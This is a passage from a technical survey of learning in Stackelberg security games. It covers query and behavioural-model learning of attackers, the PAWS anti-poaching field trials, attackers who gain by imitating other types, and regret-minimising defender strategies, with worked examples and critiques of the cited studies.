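Their algorithm for these general games also has flaws, according to Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*. It assumes that the attacker breaks ties in whichever way suits the algorithm, and there are games in which it fails even so. It also picks random commitments without limiting how many digits they have. A commitment can then land so close to a boundary that the halving search needs exponentially many steps to separate the two. Bacchiocchi and colleagues draw their random commitments from a finite grid instead, and test each corner of a region by querying a point just inside it. Their algorithm drops the awkward assumptions and succeeds with probability 1 − ζ after roughly

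$$n^2\left(m^7 L\log\tfrac{1}{\zeta}+\tbinom{m+n}{m}\right)$$

queries. The last term is still exponential when *m* and *n* grow together, as Peng and colleagues' result requires.

For a security game with ten targets, Blum and colleagues' query count is about 3 million times *L*, and Peng and colleagues' is 1,000 times *L*. The Clinch algorithm, which Haghtalab and colleagues designed in 2022 with patient attackers in mind, needs about 100 times *L*. But if an attacker has to watch for a month before it knows the coverage, even 1,000 queries take 83 years. Some of the queries are also commitments that no sensible defender would choose, like the one that leaves C unguarded.

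### Fitting a model of an imperfect attacker

The other family of methods starts from attack records that the defender already has. It assumes that the attacker chooses by quantal response and looks for the parameters that best explain the record. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey, describes a common variant in which a subjective utility replaces the attacker's expected payoff. The subjective utility is a weighted sum of a target's features, usually

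$$S_j = w_1 c_j + w_2 r^a_j + w_3 p^a_j,$$

where $c_j$, $r^a_j$ and $p^a_j$ are the coverage and the attacker's payoffs, as before, and $S_j$ takes the place of $\lambda U_j$ in the quantal response formula. The weights allow for people who, for example, fear capture more than the odds justify, and in experiments with human players this variant predicted choices better than plain quantal response.

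Maximum likelihood chooses the weights that give the observed attacks the highest probability. If attack *i* fell on target $j_i$, the defender maximises

$$\ell(w)=\sum_i\Bigl(S_{j_i}-\ln\sum_k e^{S_k}\Bigr),$$

with each *S* calculated from the coverage in force at the time.

A small fit shows how this works. Take the earlier two-target game and suppose the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, so it replaces the last two terms of $S_j$ with an unknown constant for each target. Only the difference between the constants, *v*, affects the attacker's choice. The model then gives

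$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = v + w\,(c_A-c_B).$$

The records contain 100 attacks at coverage (1/2, 1/2), 73 of them on A, and 100 at (3/4, 1/4), 50 of them on A. The model has two unknowns, so it can match both observed rates exactly, and matching them maximizes the likelihood. The first rate gives *v* = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99, and the second gives *v* + *w*/2 = 0, so *w* ≈ −1.99. The defender can now predict the attacks at any coverage and pick the best one, which is about (0.63, 0.37). It expects −0.47 there, compared with −0.50 at either coverage it has tried.

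That is a small gain from 200 attacks' worth of data. An attacker this erratic is hard to steer, so knowing its preferences helps much less than it did against a perfectly rational attacker, where it added a quarter of a unit per round. The estimate of *w* is also rough, with a standard error of about 0.6.

*Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) examines how varied the records have to be. It lets each target's utility be its own linear function of coverage, which leaves 2*n* − 1 unknowns for *n* targets, since adding a constant to every utility changes nothing. Each commitment yields *n* − 1 ratios between attack rates, each of which gives one equation. Two commitments therefore give 2*n* − 2 equations, one too few, but three are enough if they differ sufficiently. The paper solves the equations in closed form and bounds the number of attacks the defender must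 see under each commitment. If every estimated utility is within ε of the truth, for ε up to 1/4, the commitment chosen using the estimates is within 8ε of optimal.

An attacker who makes mistakes is easier to learn about than a perfectly rational one, which always responds to the same commitment in the same way and reveals nothing about the targets it doesn't choose. An erratic attacker attacks each target some of the time, and the defender can infer from the frequencies how it ranks them all. The defender can therefore learn from any three sufficiently different commitments, including ones that already look good, and avoid the risky queries of the previous method.

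The model's predictions depend heavily on how varied the recorded commitments are. An earlier analysis, *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015), found that the number of observations needed to fit the subjective-utility model grows only slightly faster than the number of targets. But that guarantee covers predictions for commitments like those in the records. A model fitted only to bad patrols may predict attacks under bad patrols very well and still fail to identify the best patrol. In the experiments by Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues with data from human players, fitting on the three most different commitments predicted choices better than fitting on the three most similar in 19 of 22 games in one data set and 7 of 8 in another.

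In their simulations with 8 to 16 targets, the error in the predicted attack probabilities fell to 2 percentage points or less once each commitment had more than 2,000 attacks. They consider that many attacks realistic for wildlife protection, because rangers in some areas find more than a thousand snares a year. But at that rate, observing 2,000 attacks for each of three commitments would take six years, and the poachers would have to behave the same way throughout.

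### Predicting poaching in the field

The best-known use of this approach outside the laboratory is the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), which predicts where poachers will set snares and plans ranger patrols accordingly. It began with behavioural models of the kind just described and later moved to more flexible machine learning. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) divide each park into one-kilometre squares and the year into periods of two or three months. For each square, they use terrain, roads, villages, animal density and the previous period's patrols to predict whether rangers will find signs of poaching. They train on only three years of data at a time because changes in ranger numbers, prices and logging make older records less predictive.

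Rangers' reports of snares are reliable, but when they find nothing they may have missed one. The system therefore trains several classifiers, each ignoring "nothing found" reports from squares that rangers patrolled less than some minimum distance, and combines their predictions. A planner then looks for routes that start and end at a patrol post and maximise the expected number of detections, with a penalty where the predictions are uncertain. Xu and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty increases detection by 30% on average. However, they scored the plans on the penalised objective itself, which favours plans designed for it, and did not have rangers test the routes.

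The field tests evaluated the predictions. In the first, at Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, rangers spent a month in suggested areas and found three sets of snares, more than in 91% of earlier months, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). This test had no control group. A second test in the same park compared 27 areas, and rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas where the model predicted a high threat as in areas where it predicted a low threat. Gholami and colleagues (2017), in *Taking It for a Test Drive*, also report more snared animals in the high-threat areas. Xu and colleagues note that only 9% of the areas in the second test were high-risk.

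They ran their own tests at Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose high-, medium- and low-risk areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, and did not tell the rangers the risk levels. The table gives the number of patrolled squares where rangers found signs of poaching.

| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
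| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The differences are statistically significant in both parks (p ≈ 0.01 for Murchison Falls, and 0.02 and 0.007 for the two Srepok trials), although the test treats neighbouring squares as independent, which they probably aren't.

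The Srepok results are more convincing than those from Murchison Falls, where rangers walked much farther in high-risk squares and so had more chance of finding snares there. In the first Murchison Falls trial, they walked about 4 km per high-risk square and 1.3 km per low-risk square. Per 100 km, they found signs of poaching in about 8 high-risk squares and 16 low-risk ones, so adjusting for distance reverses the order. In the second Murchison Falls trial, the rates per 100 km were about equal in high- and medium-risk areas and much lower in low-risk areas. In the first Srepok trial, rangers walked similar distances in all three risk groups, and the rates per 100 km were about 13 for high risk, 4 for medium and 0 for low.

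Xu and colleagues take the extra effort at Murchison Falls as a sign that the model's predictions match the rangers' sense of where to look. That may be right, but then the test can't show that the predictions are better than the rangers' judgment. At Srepok, rangers removed over a thousand snares in the first month, when two or three hundred is typical. This is the most striking number, but it is hard to interpret because the number of rangers had more than doubled since 2016, and because it is compared with past averages, a kind of comparison that Xu and colleagues rightly criticise in the first Queen Elizabeth test.

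So there is good evidence that a model fitted to old patrol records can predict where snares are likely to be over the next few months, even in places that rangers seldom visit. None of these tests ran long enough to show whether poaching falls when rangers follow the predictions for years and poachers notice.

### Several attackers with unknown types

A park or a port usually faces many attackers at once. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who meets *N* attackers in every round, each belonging to one of *K* types. The defender knows what each type wants but not how common the types are or which tend to appear together. Estimating these frequencies looks very hard, since ten attackers of five possible types can appear in nearly ten million combinations.

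If the defender learns everybody's type after each round, a very simple rule works: play whatever commitment would have done best against all the attackers so far. This is the rule that failed badly against the thirteen-round cycle of attacks. It succeeds here because the combinations come independently from a fixed distribution, so the past is a fair sample of the future. With *m* defender actions, *A* actions for each attacker and *T* rounds, the regret against the best commitment is at most of order

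$$\sqrt{m\,T\log(NKAT)}.$$

The number of attackers appears only inside the logarithm. The defender only has to estimate the payoff of each commitment, not the probability of each combination. Commitments again fall into regions where every type's response is fixed and the defender's payoff is linear, and for fixed *m* the number of regions grows only polynomially with *N*. With ten attackers, five types, four attacker actions, three defender actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.07 per round after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

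Learning is much harder for a defender who sees only the attackers' actions. Personnat and colleagues' algorithm treats each region as one option in a bandit problem. It tries every region once, then repeatedly chooses the region with the highest sum of its best estimated payoff and a bonus that shrinks as the defender tries that region more often. Regret still grows only like √*T*, apart from a logarithm, but the multiplier depends on the number of regions, which in the same example could be around 500 million. The guarantee would then be uninformative for the first several billion rounds.

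### The assumption of honest responses

All of these methods treat the attacker's responses as sincere. Letchford and colleagues explain that they assume either a new attacker in every round or a myopic one so that no attacker tries to mislead the defender over time. Personnat and colleagues also assume myopic attackers, and the attacker in *Three Strategies to Success* chooses based only on the current coverage. PAWS allows for poachers who avoid places rangers have recently visited, but not for poachers who set snares to draw the rangers elsewhere.

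More data would not expose a dishonest attacker. If an attacker in the three-target game answered every query as though A were worth no more than B or C, all of its responses would fit the model, and the defender would settle on guarding each target a third of the time.

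## How an attacker gains by imitating a different type

The main objection to modelling the attacker is that an attacker who knows about the model can choose what the defender learns. To imitate a different type, the attacker only has to respond consistently as someone with different payoffs would. The defender will then work out an excellent commitment against the imitated type instead of the real attacker.

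### A lie in the two-target game

In the two-target game, an honest attacker leads the defender to coverage of (3/4, 1/4), which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 3/4 and the defender −1/4. Gan and colleagues consider an attacker who acts as if success at A were worth 1, the same as at B, instead of 3. The defender's halving search then converges to 1/2.

The defender then commits to (1/2, 1/2). The imitated type would be indifferent between the targets under this strategy, so the attacker can attack A without revealing its true type. The attacker's true expected payoff is 3/2, twice what it would have earned by behaving honestly, and the defender's falls to −1/2.

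The attacker's gain seems to depend on the imitated type being indifferent between A and B. If the defender put slightly less coverage on B, that type would strictly prefer B, and a consistent imitator would have to attack B and earn only about 1/2. A defender who decides in advance how to use what it learns can exploit this. But if the defender simply plays the best commitment it has learned, the attacker can avoid the tie by pretending that A is worth 1.02. The switching point is then about 0.505, the defender stops just short of it so that the attacker still chooses A, and the attacker still earns about 1.49.

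Imitation lowers the attacker's payoff while the defender is searching. At any coverage *c* of A between 1/2 and 3/4, the imitator has to attack B, which gives it 3 − 4*c* less than A would. The loss is 0.6 at *c* = 0.6 and nearly 1 just above 1/2. Outside this range the two types choose the same target, so the imitator loses nothing. Over a search of ten queries the attacker would therefore lose at most 10 units, which it recovers within 14 rounds from the extra 3/4 a round.

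More data won't expose the lie, because the imitator responds to every commitment as an honest attacker who values A at 1 would. A defender who initially considers an honest attacker ten times as likely as an imitator will still think so after a thousand attacks.

Any evidence against the lie has to come from elsewhere, such as the market price of whatever the attacker is stealing. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which poachers' payoffs depend on black-market prices. A ranger patrols one of two areas, and a poacher who gets caught loses 1. Successful poaching pays 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2 under one set of prices, and 1 in either area under the other. The ranger considers the two sets of prices equally likely.

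Under the uneven prices, an honest poacher leads the ranger to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives the poacher an expected payoff of 0 and the ranger 1/2. If the poacher instead acts as if prices were even, the ranger splits its time equally, which raises the poacher's payoff to 1 and lowers the ranger's to 0. A poacher facing even prices would do worse by pretending they were uneven, because the ranger would patrol area 1 more. With ties broken in the ranger's favor, the poacher would then have to poach there, for an expected payoff of −1/2 instead of 0.

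### Why the best lie leads to maximin

The lie in the two-target game leads the defender to its maximin strategy, which it could have chosen without learning anything. Gan and colleagues prove a similar result for security games in which each guard can protect any one target and the attacker can imitate any type that prefers success to failure at every target. Whatever the attacker's true payoffs are, at least one of its optimal lies leads the defender to a maximin strategy. Nguyen and Xu prove the same theorem in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*.

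The proof starts from a limit on what any lie can achieve. Let $\bar u$ be the payoff that maximin guarantees. Whatever type the defender believes it faces, it will not settle for a commitment that it expects to pay less than $\bar u$, since maximin would pay at least that. Whichever target *i* the attacker ends up attacking, the defender must therefore cover it enough to earn $\bar u$ there, which means coverage of at least

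$$z_i=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\bar u-p^d_i}{r^d_i-p^d_i}\right\}.$$

No consistent lie can reduce the coverage of the attacked target below this floor, but some maximin strategy puts every target exactly at its floor. An attacker who induces this strategy can attack the target it truly likes best, where coverage is as low as any such lie could make it.

The attacker can lead the defender to play maximin by imitating a type whose gains are exactly the defender's losses, because maximin is the best commitment in such a zero-sum game. If maximin leaves the attacker's favourite target unguarded, the attacker may also have to adjust the payoffs it pretends to have there, so that attacking it looks rational.

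In the earlier game with three targets, where the attacker gains 3 at A and 2 at B or C, every floor is 1/3. The lie raises the attacker's payoff from 3/2 to 2 and lowers the defender's from −1/2 to −2/3.

The floors differ when some targets matter more to the defender than others. Nguyen and Xu give an example with one guard and these payoffs:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
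| Defender, if the attack fails | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Defender, if it succeeds | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Attacker, if it succeeds | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker, if it fails | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Against an honest attacker, the defender covers each target a third of the time, the attacker attacks target 3, and both expect 1/3. The maximin strategy is (2/3, 1/3, 0), which leaves target 3 unguarded, so a lying attacker earns 1 there and the defender earns 0. The attacker would rather draw the guard away from target 1, where success is worth 2, but it can't because the defender has so much to lose there that the minimum coverage is 2/3.

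A stronger version of the theorem applies when the maximin strategy is fully mixed, meaning that it covers each target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Every optimal lie then leads the defender to play maximin, and one such lie is to imitate the zero-sum type, an attacker who wants the opposite of what the defender wants. The defender therefore gains no protection from ruling out strange attacker types unless it can also rule out this one, which is about the most natural type to suspect in security.

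Simulations by Gan and colleagues support this. They measured how much of its payoff against an honest attacker a credulous defender keeps when the attacker can lie, in the worst case over the possible attacker types. With 100 randomly generated types, the defender lost very little by ignoring the possibility of lies. When the 100 always included the zero-sum type, a credulous defender did much worse than one with the best possible plan for dealing with lies.

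Nguyen and Xu studied attackers who can only lie within limits, for example by shifting each payoff within a narrow interval. For each target, their method finds the permitted lie that minimises the target's coverage while keeping it the attacker's apparent best choice. This requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables. The method then picks the target with the highest true payoff. Across 250 random games per setting, attackers gained significantly from lying and defenders lost significantly. Both effects grew when the intervals were wider or the attacker could lie about more targets.

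The theorem implies that the defender may make many queries only to reach a strategy it could have calculated before making any. However, a consistent imitator can't push the defender's eventual payoff below what maximin guarantees, so once learning is over, the most the defender can lose to the deception is the gain it hoped to get from learning.

Gan and colleagues note that their model ignores both players' payoffs during learning, on the assumption that learning is quick and the result lasts for many rounds. They also note that it assumes the attacker never stops imitating the other type.

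The second omission is less serious than it looks for the optimal lie, because the attacker's final attack is already its true best response to the defender's commitment. But a different lie can make it profitable for the attacker to stop imitating the false type. If the attacker in the two-target game pretends that B is worth 3 and A only 1, the defender moves to (1/4, 3/4). Attacking B consistently then earns the attacker only 1/4, while a single surprise attack on A earns 9/4 in expectation, more than the 3/2 from the optimal lie. The defender's expected payoff in that round is −3/4, which is worse than maximin, so the guarantee fails against an attacker who eventually abandons the imitation. The defender can also see from the surprise attack that something is wrong, and how often the attacker can repeat it depends on how the defender learns.

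### Lies in other Stackelberg games

The maximin theorem depends on the structure of security games. Nguyen and Xu show that it fails in a game where the defender and attacker want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. If both go to the opera, the defender gets 2 and the attacker gets 1. These payoffs are reversed if both go to basketball, and both players get nothing if they go to different places. If the attacker is honest, the defender commits to the opera and the attacker earns 1. If the attacker pretends to be the zero-sum type, the defender goes to basketball with probability 2/3, and the attacker earns 4/3 on average by going there.

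A better lie is for the attacker to pretend to prefer basketball to opera whether or not the defender comes along. The defender then commits to basketball, so the attacker gets 2 and the defender gets 1, as if the attacker had committed first. The defender's payoff is still above its maximin value of 2/3.

In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show which outcomes an attacker can bring about in general by giving false responses. To steer the defender to a particular commitment, the attacker gives the response it wants at that commitment and the response that is worst for the defender at every other commitment. This works exactly when the resulting outcome gives the defender at least its maximin value.

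Such a pattern might look suspicious because the commitments that draw a given response from any honest type form a convex region, and these crude threats can produce regions that aren't convex. However, Birmpas and colleagues show that the attacker can reach the same outcomes with responses that keep the regions convex. They also show how to compute, in polynomial time, fake payoffs that bring the attacker its best reachable outcome. To make that outcome the defender's only optimal choice, the attacker has to give up an arbitrarily small amount of payoff.

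Lying can multiply the attacker's payoff many times over. In one example, the attacker chooses between a safe action worth α and a gamble that yields 1 if the defender plays its second action and 0 otherwise. The defender earns 1 if it plays its first action and the attacker gambles, and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.01, an honest attacker will gamble even if the defender plays its first action 99% of the time, so the defender earns 0.99 and the attacker 0.01. An attacker who pretends that the safe action is worth 0.98 will seem willing to gamble only if the defender plays its first action at most 2% of the time. The defender therefore plays its first action 2% of the time and earns 0.02, while the attacker earns 0.98.

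### Charging the attacker for its lies

None of these results accounts for what the attacker loses by responding falsely, which can determine whether a lie is worthwhile when there are only a few rounds. Suppose the two-target game lasts two rounds and the defender knows that A is worth either 3 or 1 to the attacker. To find out which, the defender commits to covering A with probability 0.6 in the first round. It then plays the best commitment against the type it thinks it has identified. An attacker who values A at 3 loses 0.6 by attacking B in the first round and gains 0.75 in the second, so lying is worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if the discount factor were below 0.8. It would also not be worthwhile if the defender had covered A with probability 0.55 in the first round, because the attacker would then lose 0.8 by attacking B.

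The defender in this example assumes the first attack is honest, whereas *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who expects lies. The attacker's type is drawn at random from a list with known probabilities, and only the attacker sees the result. The two sides then play two or three rounds, moving at the same time in each. After every round, the defender uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the attacker's type, taking into account how often each type would have attacked that target, either honestly or to deceive.

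The paper looks for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of plans in which each side does the best it can against the other at every point that play reaches, given those beliefs. In the last round, the attacker has no reason to lie. In earlier rounds, it adds the immediate payoff from each target to the future payoff from attacking it. Both plans are optimal when a set of products all equal zero, so the algorithm searches for plans that make the largest product as small as possible. If that product reaches zero, the plans are an equilibrium. The search is slow even though the paper proves that the players can ignore the defender's past moves. Three-round games with five targets took more than 24 minutes.

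Nguyen, Wang and colleagues generated 220 random games for each setting, with rewards between 1 and 10 and penalties between −10 and −1. They counted an attack as a lie if another target would have given the attacker a higher payoff in that round. With two attacker types, lying was most common when the defender was unsure which type it faced. If the defender is almost certain of the type from the start, one misleading attack does little to change its belief.

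Attackers also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the number of guards approached the number of targets. They were somewhat more likely to lie in the first round of a three-round game than of a two-round game, since a successful lie then benefits them for longer. Attackers who lied in the first round tended to lie again in the second, while those who started honestly rarely began lying in the second round if the defender had considered their true type likely from the outset.

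The paper then compares payoffs in three-round games with five targets. When the defender wrongly assumed that a rational attacker was myopic, the attacker gained significantly and the defender lost significantly. Both effects shrank drastically when the defender took possible deception into account. This is encouraging, but the equilibrium assumes that the defender knows the full list of attacker types, their payoffs and their probabilities, which is much of what a real defender would be trying to learn.

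### Pretending to be careless

An attacker can also misrepresent how rational it is. Suppose the defender in the two-target game knows the attacker's payoffs but must estimate λ, the rationality parameter in the quantal response formula. The defender's best coverage of A depends on that estimate. The table shows what happens if the attacker is in fact perfectly rational and attacks A.

| Defender's estimate of λ | Coverage of A | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
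|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.96 | −0.32 |
| Just above 0 | 0.625 | 1.125 | −0.375 |

A defender who expects mistakes keeps more of the guard's time at B, so a rational attacker gains by seeming careless.

In *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and He (2021) ask whether one attacker can gain by imitating a different type when most of the data come from others. The attackers all have the same payoffs, which the defender knows, but different levels of rationality. One is perfectly rational and controls a fixed share of the attacks. The others make mistakes but don't try to deceive the defender. The defender can't tell who made which attack, much as rangers can't tell who set a snare, so it fits a single rationality parameter, λ, to all the attacks and then commits to a strategy once.

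The deceiver has to solve three nested problems. Its attacks determine the defender's estimate of λ, the estimate determines the coverage, and the coverage determines the deceiver's payoff. The paper's algorithm, GAMBO, starts from some allocation of attacks and improves it step by step. If $z_i$ is the number of attacks on target *i* under a given commitment, $x_j$ the later coverage of target *j* and $U$ the deceiver's later payoff, the effect of one more attack on *i* is

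$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial z_i}=\sum_j \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_j}\cdot\frac{d x_j}{d\lambda}\cdot\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial z_i}.$$

There is no formula for λ or the coverage, but the algorithm can use the conditions an optimum must satisfy to work out how each would change as the attacks change. It treats the number of attacks as continuous, shifts attacks in the direction that raises $U$, moves to the nearest allocation the deceiver's share allows, and repeats.

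Nguyen, Sinha and He drew five random defender commitments for each simulated game and sampled 50 honest attacks under each commitment. They averaged each result over more than 3,000 games. In games with 40 targets, the deceiver pushed the estimated λ close to zero, earned significantly more than it would have by attacking honestly, and significantly reduced the defender's payoff. It gained most when the honest attackers' own choices were close to random, and its advantage grew with its share of the attacks.

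However, the deceiver in this model maximises only its payoff after the defender has finished learning. It can make misleading attacks up to the limit without penalty, and penalising them could change the result. Suppose honest attackers with λ = 1 have made 100 attacks in the two-target game at coverage (1/2, 1/2), 73 of them on A. If a deceiver adds 45 attacks on B, the totals become 73 and 72, so the defender estimates λ at almost zero and chooses a coverage of 0.625 for A. If the deceiver had made 45 honest attacks on A instead, the estimate would have been about 1.5 and the coverage about 0.630. The deceiver gains only about 0.015 per later attack but loses 1 unit on each false attack, so it would need nearly 3,000 later attacks to recover its losses. The simulated games have many more targets and may offer much better returns, but the reported gains don't show whether they would have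 outweighed the losses from the misleading attacks.

### Manipulation over several steps

*Behavioral Learning in Security Games* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2023) includes the payoff an attacker loses by misleading the defender. At each step, the defender refits a behavioural model to all past patrols and attacks, then plays the best strategy against the fitted model. The attacker makes up to 50 attacks per step and maximises its total payoff over four or eight steps, so it may attack poor targets early on if the later patrols let it recover the loss.

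An early attack affects every later fit, and therefore every later patrol. To plan its attacks, the attacker simulates the defender's calculations and works out how a small change in each attack would affect their results. It then adjusts the whole plan with the same kind of gradient method that GAMBO uses. The method may stop at a plan that is only locally best, so Nguyen and Sinha run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

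They tested it on 60 random games, ranging from zero-sum games to games with unrelated payoffs, with enough guards for half the targets. The defender used one of three models: plain quantal response, the subjective-utility variant, or SHARP, which adds probability weighting to the subjective-utility variant. The attacker did not always know which model the defender used. The table gives the attacker's average payoff per step, over four steps with 12 targets, when it assumed the defender used plain quantal response.

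| Situation | Attacker's payoff per step |
|---|---|
| Defender uses plain quantal response, as assumed | 1.03 |
| Defender uses subjective utility | 0.41 |
| Defender uses SHARP | 0.20 |
| No manipulation | 0.03 |

The attacker gained even when it guessed the wrong model, though much less than when it guessed correctly. The defender suffered a significant loss either way.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of lying. In the case without manipulation, both players use their equilibrium strategies, so the defender treats the attacker as perfectly rational and doesn't learn. In the other cases, the defender fits a model of an imperfect attacker, and this can help a rational attacker even without deception. The λ table shows that in the two-target game, a rational attacker gets 0.96 instead of 0.75 if the defender just assumes λ = 10. A fairer baseline would have been a learning defender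 facing an attacker who best-responds at every step.

In one case with 12 targets, an attacker who manipulated the defender did worse than one who didn't. The attacker had assumed the defender used SHARP, the most complex model, but the defender used plain quantal response. Nguyen and Sinha suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the defender's model should assume a simple one.

The attacker's average gain per step was smaller over eight steps than over four. Nguyen and Sinha's explanation is that the attacker has to keep giving up reward to imitate another type, while later attacks change the fitted model less and less. An earlier version of their study, *The Art of Manipulation* (2022), also tested defenders with guards for only 30% of the targets and found that manipulation had less effect on them.

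### When lying does not pay

Gan and colleagues note that an attacker whose interests match the defender's has no reason to lie, because it does best when the defender knows exactly what it wants. An attacker whose interests are completely opposed to the defender's also has no reason to lie, at least about payoffs. Nguyen and Xu prove that honesty is optimal in a zero-sum security game, where the honest outcome is already maximin. Attackers between these extremes do have a reason to lie, because the defender can use their true preferences to steer them towards targets where an attack does less harm.

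Lying also doesn't help the attacker if the information doesn't change what the defender does. Ahmadi and colleagues give a simple case in which one of the defender's two actions is better whatever the attacker does, so the attacker can't influence the defender's choice.

Some lies help both sides. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, but a player always does better by defecting. If the attacker is honest about preferring to defect, both players defect. If it convinces the defender that it prefers mutual cooperation, and keeps acting as if it does, the defender can safely commit to cooperating, and both lose only 1.

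Nguyen, Wang and colleagues also find a case in which a patient attacker loses nothing by being honest. The game has one guard, two targets and two attacker types, with positive rewards and negative penalties for both sides. The defender openly commits in each round and doesn't choose its commitments at random. Under these conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker gives its honest best response every time. Lying was profitable in the earlier two-target game because the defender there believed whatever the responses suggested, while a defender in equilibrium allows for lies. The theorem does not rule out other equilibria in which the attacker lies, and Nguyen, Wang and colleagues leave games with more targets or types to future work.

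## Assume nothing about the opponent and minimise regret

An imitating attacker succeeds because the defender uses the attacker's responses to infer what the attacker wants. The defender can skip that inference and instead keep a running score of how well each of its own actions would have done, favouring those with high scores. This method requires no assumptions about the attacker's payoffs, rationality or learning rule. It guarantees low regret against every possible sequence of attacks, including one that an attacker designs with full knowledge of how the defender learns.

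### Exponential weights

The rule has to be random, because an opponent can exploit any predictable one. The standard choice is exponential weights. Let $U_a$ be the total that action *a* would have earned so far, with payoffs between 0 and *h*. In Hartline's version, the defender plays *a* with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^{U_a/h}}{\sum_b (1+\varepsilon)^{U_b/h}},$$

where ε is a learning rate. Suppose a guard earns 1 for standing at the gate that the attacker chooses and 0 otherwise. After three attacks on the left gate and one on the right, a defender with ε = 1 has weights of 8 and 2, so it stands at the left gate with probability 80%. With ε = 0.1 the probability is only 55%. A high rate adapts quickly but makes the defender easier to push around.

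The guarantee has a short proof. Let *W* be the sum of the weights, which starts at *k* if there are *k* actions. A round multiplies the weight of action *a* by $(1+\varepsilon)^{u_a/h}$, where $u_a$ is what *a* would have paid in that round. This factor is at most $1+\varepsilon u_a/h$, so *W* grows by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon x/h$, where *x* is the defender's expected payoff in the round. After *n* rounds, *W* is therefore at most $k\,e^{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{ALG}/h}$, where ALG is the defender's total expected payoff. But *W* is also at least the weight of the best single action, $(1+\varepsilon)^{\mathrm{OPT}/h}$, where OPT is what that action would have earned in total. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

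$$\mathrm{ALG}\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{OPT}-\frac{h}{\varepsilon}\ln k .$$

Choosing $\varepsilon=\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ makes the average regret at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. With ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.30 after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions. For twenty guards with a million possible assignments, it is 0.074 after 10,000 rounds.

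The proof does not depend on where the payoffs come from. It holds even if the attacker knows the defender's exact probabilities, as long as the attacker chooses its move before the defender draws its action.

A defender often sees only the payoff of the action it took. It can then estimate the payoff of every action by dividing the payoff it saw by the probability of choosing that action, and entering zero for the others. If the defender chooses an action 10% of the time and the action pays 0.5, the estimate is 5 when the defender chooses it and 0 when it doesn't, which averages to the true payoff of 0.5. Hartline quotes a regret bound of $2.63\,h\sqrt{(k\ln k)/n}$ for this version, or about 0.13 in the ten-action example after 10,000 rounds.

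In a zero-sum game, low regret gives a defender nearly the best guarantee it could want. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that the attacker in such a game can't average more than its equilibrium payoff against any no-regret rule, however the attacker varies its play. In other games, the defender's long-run average payoff still can't fall below its maximin payoff, because some fixed action does at least that well against whatever mix of attacks took place.

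### Attackers in any order

In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) adapt regret minimisation to security games, where the defender openly commits to a strategy and attackers respond. Each round, the defender faces one attacker from a known list of *k* types, who best-responds to that round's commitment. The types can arrive in any order. The benchmark is the best fixed commitment against the same sequence of attackers, allowing for how each would have responded to it.

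There are infinitely many commitments, so exponential weights doesn't apply directly. Balcan and colleagues get round this with the regions from query learning, now drawn so that no type changes its response within one. The best commitment lies at a corner of a region, or right next to one where a tie would go the wrong way. The number of corners is exponential in the number of targets *n*, but only its logarithm enters the bound. If the defender learns each attacker's type after the round, its total regret over *T* rounds is at most of order

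$$\sqrt{T\,n^2k\log(nk)}.$$

The defender draws a corner at random and shows the attacker the commitment it drew, which differs from committing to the average. In the two-target game, a defender who tosses a coin between covering A with probability 0.7 and 0.8 has an expected payoff of −0.3 half the time and −0.8 the other half, or −0.55 overall. Committing to the average probability, 0.75, would have given an expected payoff of −0.25.

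If the defender sees only which target the attacker chose, it has to estimate how common the types are. For example, if there are two types and, under some commitment, one would attack A and the other B, the defender can use that commitment at a few random moments and estimate how common each type is from the share of attacks on each target. It can then estimate what every other commitment would have earned over the same period. Balcan and colleagues show that *k* test commitments are always enough, and the regret is then of order $T^{2/3}nk\log^{1/3}(nk)$. This result requires the sequence of attackers to be fixed before play begins, whereas the bound for a defender who learns each attacker's type also holds when the sequence reacts to the defender's past play.

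One version of the method has the practical advantage of changing its commitment only about once every √*T* rounds, which gives attackers time to watch the patrols and respond properly, as the theory assumes they do.

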